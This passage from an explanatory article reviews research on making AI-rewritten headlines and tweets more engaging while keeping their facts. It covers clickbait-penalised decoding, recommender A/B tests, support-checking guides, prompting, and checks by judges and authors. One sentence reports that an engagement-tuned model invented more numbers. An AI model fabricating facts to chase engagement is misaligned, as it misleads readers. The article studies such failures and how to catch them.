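| References | Leave something abstract for a moment without misleading | Use vague names or pronouns to provoke curiosity |
| Addressing the reader | Hints at why the story matters to them | Urges them to click |
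| Narrative | Signals that there is more to read but gives the essentials | Leaves out the outcome to create a cliffhanger |
| Unexpected connections | Link subjects in a new way that the facts support | Force a misleading link between unrelated subjects |
| Questions | Express a real uncertainty | Imply a false premise or exaggerated stakes |

An editor could use this list as a checklist, but the models that steer the writing learned only from the right-hand column. To create training data, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite neutral Reuters headlines as clickbait, using up to three of the devices in each. The original headlines served as the neutral examples, and the data included no lively but acceptable headlines.

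Some of the labels also look doubtful. When prompted for lists or superlatives, the model turned a report about stowaways into "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry", which contains neither.

The team trained two guide models on these headlines. One estimates how likely a headline is to be clickbait, and the other estimates how strongly it uses each device. Both have to score unfinished headlines, so the team trained them on every opening fragment of each headline, giving each fragment the same labels as the full headline. Very short fragments had less weight in training, because an opening such as "The White House" could begin a clickbait headline or an ordinary one.

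In tests, the clickbait guide ranked a clickbait headline above a neutral one more than 99% of the time. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test and the training clickbait from the same instructions, so the guide may partly have learned to distinguish GPT-4o-mini's style from Reuters's. Its accuracy on real clickbait is unknown.

As the model writes, each candidate for the next word gets the score

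$$\ln p(y \mid x) + \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,S_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,S_{\text{cb}}$$

Here $x$ is the headline so far, $y$ is the candidate and $p$ is the probability the writing model gives $y$. $S_{\text{cb}}$ is the clickbait score of the headline with $y$ added. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is the engagement score, which is the sum of the scores for the devices the user wants minus the sum for those the user wants to avoid. The two $\lambda$ values set how much the guides count.

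Suppose the next word could be "shocking" or "expected", with these invented scores, and that $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ is 1:

| | "Shocking" | "Expected" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Engagement score | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Clickbait score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total without the clickbait penalty | −0.60 | −1.25 |
| Total with the penalty | −1.50 | −1.35 |

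The penalty changes "shocking" from much more likely than "expected" to slightly less likely. A model that samples words in proportion to their adjusted probabilities would still choose "shocking" about 46% of the time if these were the only two options, so the penalty makes clickbait less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Did the facts survive?

Aperstein and colleagues conclude that combining the two guides makes headlines "more semantically faithful to the source content" as well as more restrained. Their own examples don't support this very well. These are the five headlines they published from the version with the clickbait penalty:

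| Source headline | Rewrite with the penalty | Lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says" | "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" | The amount |
| "European football: Harry Kane breaks personal record, Dortmund suffer loss" | "European Football: Can Harry Kane's Unstoppable Form Breed a New Era of Success?" | The record and Dortmund's loss |
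| "Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling" | "Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck" | The gambling |
| "Arctic drilling hits speed bumps in U.S. tax bill" | "Frozen ambitions stall in Washington's fiscal freeze" | The Arctic, the drilling and the tax bill |
| "Apple case exposes ongoing government rift over encryption policy" | "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets" | The government, and "policy" became "secrets" |

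The Lockheed headline is a question about what the deal will cost taxpayers, but it omits the figure that would help to answer it. Without the penalty, the system wrote "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?", which keeps the figure. In four of the five cases, the version without the penalty kept more of the source text. Other details kept in these versions were Dortmund's defeat, "high-stakes bets" and "encryption policy". In the fifth case, both versions lost the Arctic and the drilling.

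This isn't surprising, because the formula has no term that compares the new headline with the source. Both guides take only the new headline as input. Only the writing model's probabilities depend on the source, and the guides can override them.

The five examples show that suppressing clickbait style doesn't by itself preserve facts. They can't show that the penalty causes facts to disappear, or how often facts disappear. The team evaluated the rewrites by example only and left human judgements and real engagement to future work.

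### What a clickbait penalty costs in clicks

The best evidence from live traffic on the downsides of penalising clickbait comes from Seznam.cz, a Czech web company that recommends articles, videos and podcasts to millions of people a day. In *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*, Blahut, Koupil and colleagues scored each title for clickbait and ran A/B tests of four ways to recommend the worst items less often. They did not rewrite any titles.

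The simplest method multiplies an item's ranking score by a factor that falls as the clickbait score rises from 0 to 1. The team's formula keeps 98% of the ranking score for an item with a clickbait score of 0.1, 70% at 0.3, and about 42% at 0.5.

The other three methods change the ranking model. One trains a small, separate part of the model to capture the effect of clickbait, then sets the clickbait score to zero when recommending. Another penalizes the model during training for predicting high click-through rates for clickbait. The third uses reinforcement learning on a sample of the available articles.

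| Method | Displays of heavy clickbait | Clicks | Time spent | Immediate exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ranking score | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Separate part for clickbait | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Training penalty | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

An immediate exit is when a reader clicks on an item and leaves almost at once. The team preferred the simplest method, which removed more than three-quarters of heavy clickbait displays and reduced clicks by only 2.9%. With the training penalty, people clicked much less but spent slightly more time on what they opened.

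These results suggest that a platform can discourage clickbait while losing fairly few clicks. They don't show how many clicks an article loses when its title becomes plainer, because the test changed which items people saw and not the wording. The scorer also used only the titles, so it couldn't detect lost facts.

### Comparing each word with the source

Guided decoding can include the comparison that the headline system lacks. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge whether the source text supports an unfinished sentence. They count a fragment as supported if some sensible way of finishing it would be true to the source. If the guide thinks a candidate word probably makes the text unsupported, the word's score changes by

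$$\lambda \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the source supports the text with that word added. The penalty applies only when $p$ is below 0.5. If $p$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the word becomes nine times less likely relative to words that the guide accepts. In the team's example, a model summarising a story about a former goalkeeper was about to call him Jeremy, and the penalty steered it to the correct name, Nicky.

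On one collection of news articles, this raised the share of supported sentences in a model's summaries from 81.5% to 87.0%, and on another from 87.9% to 90.8%. Fluency hardly changed, and writing took about 1.4 times as long. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) had proposed looking ahead during writing, where the system finishes a temporary summary for each candidate word and scores that instead. Harary and colleagues found that looking ahead took about 26 times as long as their method and improved faithfulness less.

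Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on engagement-tuned headlines. The guide is much worse at catching errors in the first third of a sentence than later, so it might miss a false detail at the start of a headline. The method also needs access to the writing model's raw score for every candidate word, which many commercial services don't provide.

Like other checks for support, the guide also misses omissions, so it would accept "an allergen" in place of "almonds".

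### Asking for engagement in the prompt

Prompting is much easier than guided decoding and works with any model. In *Engagement-driven Persona Prompting for Rewriting News Tweets*, Pillai, Fokkens and van Atteveldt (2025) tested 18 combinations of models and prompts on tweets from ten Dutch newspapers. Some prompts gave the model the persona of an experienced Dutch journalist who wants more likes, retweets and replies "while maintaining factual integrity".

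In some cases, the language model also received feedback on its drafts. The team trained a program to predict whether a tweet would rank in the top quarter for engagement relative to the newspaper's number of followers. The language model wrote a formal, a factual and a casual version of each tweet, and the program labelled each version "high" or "low". The team then gave the model these labels, and it rewrote the versions.

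GPT-4o did best with both the persona and the feedback:

| Style | Low tweets predicted to become high | Similarity to the original (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 57% | 0.86 |
| Factual | 56% | 0.84 |
| Casual | 67% | 0.76 |

The casual style gained the most predicted engagement and moved furthest from the original as measured by similarity scores, but those scores don't match people's judgements very well. Two Dutch speakers rated how well the rewrite preserved the content in 150 pairs of tweets. The average was 4.3 out of 5, with about 4.6 for formal rewrites, 4.3 for casual and 4.2 for factual. The differences between styles were not statistically significant, so casual rewrites did not clearly lose more content than the others.

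This may be because casual rewrites often kept the original sentence and added a short comment. For example, one rewrite added "Strange, right?" to a tweet about a Russian discount shop opening in Belgium during the war in Ukraine, and kept the tweet's facts. The raters noticed that the factual style tended to shorten the text, which may explain its slightly lower score. They also thought the comments added in casual rewrites could become repetitive.

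All the engagement with the tweets in this study is predicted, and the program that gave the feedback also scored the results. The study can't show whether the request for factual integrity helped, because the persona prompt included other changes. In the experiment with simulated audiences, a similar request didn't stop one of the two models from inventing more numbers after tuning. A more specific instruction, such as "keep the words 'transport card'", seems more promising because the model has less to interpret and the author can easily check the result.

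### Listing the facts that must survive

Models follow such instructions fairly reliably when the list is short. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the required keywords 98% of the time when that was its only instruction. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to write text containing random words. It included every word 98% of the time when given three words, but only 13% of the time when given 15. A title rarely needs more than three or four facts, so this limit shouldn't matter much.

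The order of the list may matter more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely to include words near the start of the list, though some smaller models favoured those near the end. The models also tended to split compound words. For example, when a task required "courthouse", one model wrote about a basketball court beside somebody's house.

That example also shows the weakness of keywords. "A new card game is sweeping Osaka and Kyoto" contains the word "card" and the names of both cities, but it has nothing to do with transport. A list should therefore state each fact in full, such as "the post is about which transport card to buy", and use keywords only for names and numbers.

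Software can also force words to appear during decoding. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes one that accepts either-or conditions. For the transport-card title, the condition might be

$$(\text{card} \lor \text{pass}) \land \text{Osaka} \land \text{Kyoto}$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". The survey notes that many commercial services let users ban words, but that forcing a word to appear is harder. A ban only has to remove a word whenever it comes up, whereas a required word needs a natural place somewhere in the sentence. The program therefore has to search through many possible sentences.

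A list also makes the finished text easier to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed single facts from AI-written notes of medical consultations and asked model judges to find the problem. They measured how often a judge rated the damaged note below the intact one, where guessing gives 0.5. Eight kinds of judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when a note contained an added or altered detail, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the question, taking votes among judges and automatically optimizing the prompt didn't make the judges usable.

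The judge did better when it listed the facts from the conversation and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes that were missing a fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another version, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Listing the facts accounted for about a third of the improvement, and making a separate yes-or-no decision on each fact accounted for the rest.

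Even the better version missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. A title should be much easier to check, since it is one line long and the author can supply a list of three facts, whereas the model in the medical test had to extract a few dozen facts from a whole conversation. But no detection rate for titles has been published.

### Checking and trying again

If a title fails the check, the model can write another. How well this works seems to depend on what information the model gets from the failed check.

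In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues showed models and people an earlier answer and let them keep or revise it, without any new information. When five models guessed film ratings from reviews, revising their own answers increased every model's error, by 5% to 29%. On multiple-choice maths questions, the models' accuracy barely changed. People improved on both tasks, and their average maths score rose from 83% to 88%. The team argues that a model revising its own work without outside information is mostly answering again.

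A prompt such as "Check your title and improve it" may therefore achieve little. Telling the model "The title doesn't mention the transport card" should help, because it gives the model new information, although the study gives some reason for caution. When the team told models which answers were wrong, some did better than random changes would have and others did worse. The tasks were also quite different from writing headlines.

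Li and colleagues tested a loop in which a program finds the required words that a draft left out, the model writes new text for those words, and the model then merges the new text with the draft. For recipes with 15 required ingredients, GPT-3.5 included all of them 54% of the time without the loop and 100% of the time with it. The smallest Llama model went from 5% to 98%.

Titles may benefit less than recipes because they have to stay short. A model that adds the card might drop Kyoto to make room, so each new draft needs a full check. It also makes sense to limit attempts. If three drafts in a row lose the same fact, the original title is probably the better choice. No published experiment measures how many lost facts such a loop would restore in titles written by engagement-tuned models.

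### Approval by the author

As a last step, the author can approve the title. Creators on Xiaohongshu could refuse the suggested titles, but the team did not report how often they did or why. Pillai and colleagues also leave the choice to the journalist, and warn that a model rewarded for engagement could favour sensationalism.

There is some evidence that people notice missing facts better than models do. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-written notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. But doctors review notes as part of their job, while someone posting holiday tips may approve a catchy title after a glance. Showing the original and rewritten titles together, with any missing facts marked, would probably help, though this is also untested.

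On 1 October 2026, Google changed its advice to website owners to say that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing. *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the check covers page titles and descriptions as well as articles. Google explains in the advice that language models predict likely words and don't look up facts. It did not announce any change to its search rankings, so the advice may have little force. *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google said it made the change to match the presentations it gives at events for developers.

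In December, Google also suggested that site owners study pages with high click-through rates in its AI search features to learn how to improve other pages, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*. An owner who follows both pieces of advice would still need to check what each new title leaves out, since a fact-check may not catch an omission.

### A procedure for one title

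Nobody has tested these steps together, but they are cheap enough for a single title. For the post about transport cards, the procedure might go like this:

1. Before seeing any rewrite, the author lists the facts that the title has to keep, with the most important first. Here they are that the post is about transport cards, that it is easy to buy the wrong one, and that the advice is for Osaka and Kyoto.
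2. The author gives the model the post and the list, and asks for five lively titles that keep every listed fact and add no new ones. If the software allows guided decoding, it should penalise unsupported words as well as clickbait.
3. A second model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each listed fact in each title. It then checks that the post supports everything the title claims.
4. If no title passes, the author tells the model exactly which fact is missing or wrong and asks again. After three failed attempts, the original title stays.
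5. The author compares the most appealing title that passed with the original, and publishes it only if a traveller choosing a card would still recognise the subject. "I bought the wrong transport card for Osaka and Kyoto. Don't be me!" would pass.
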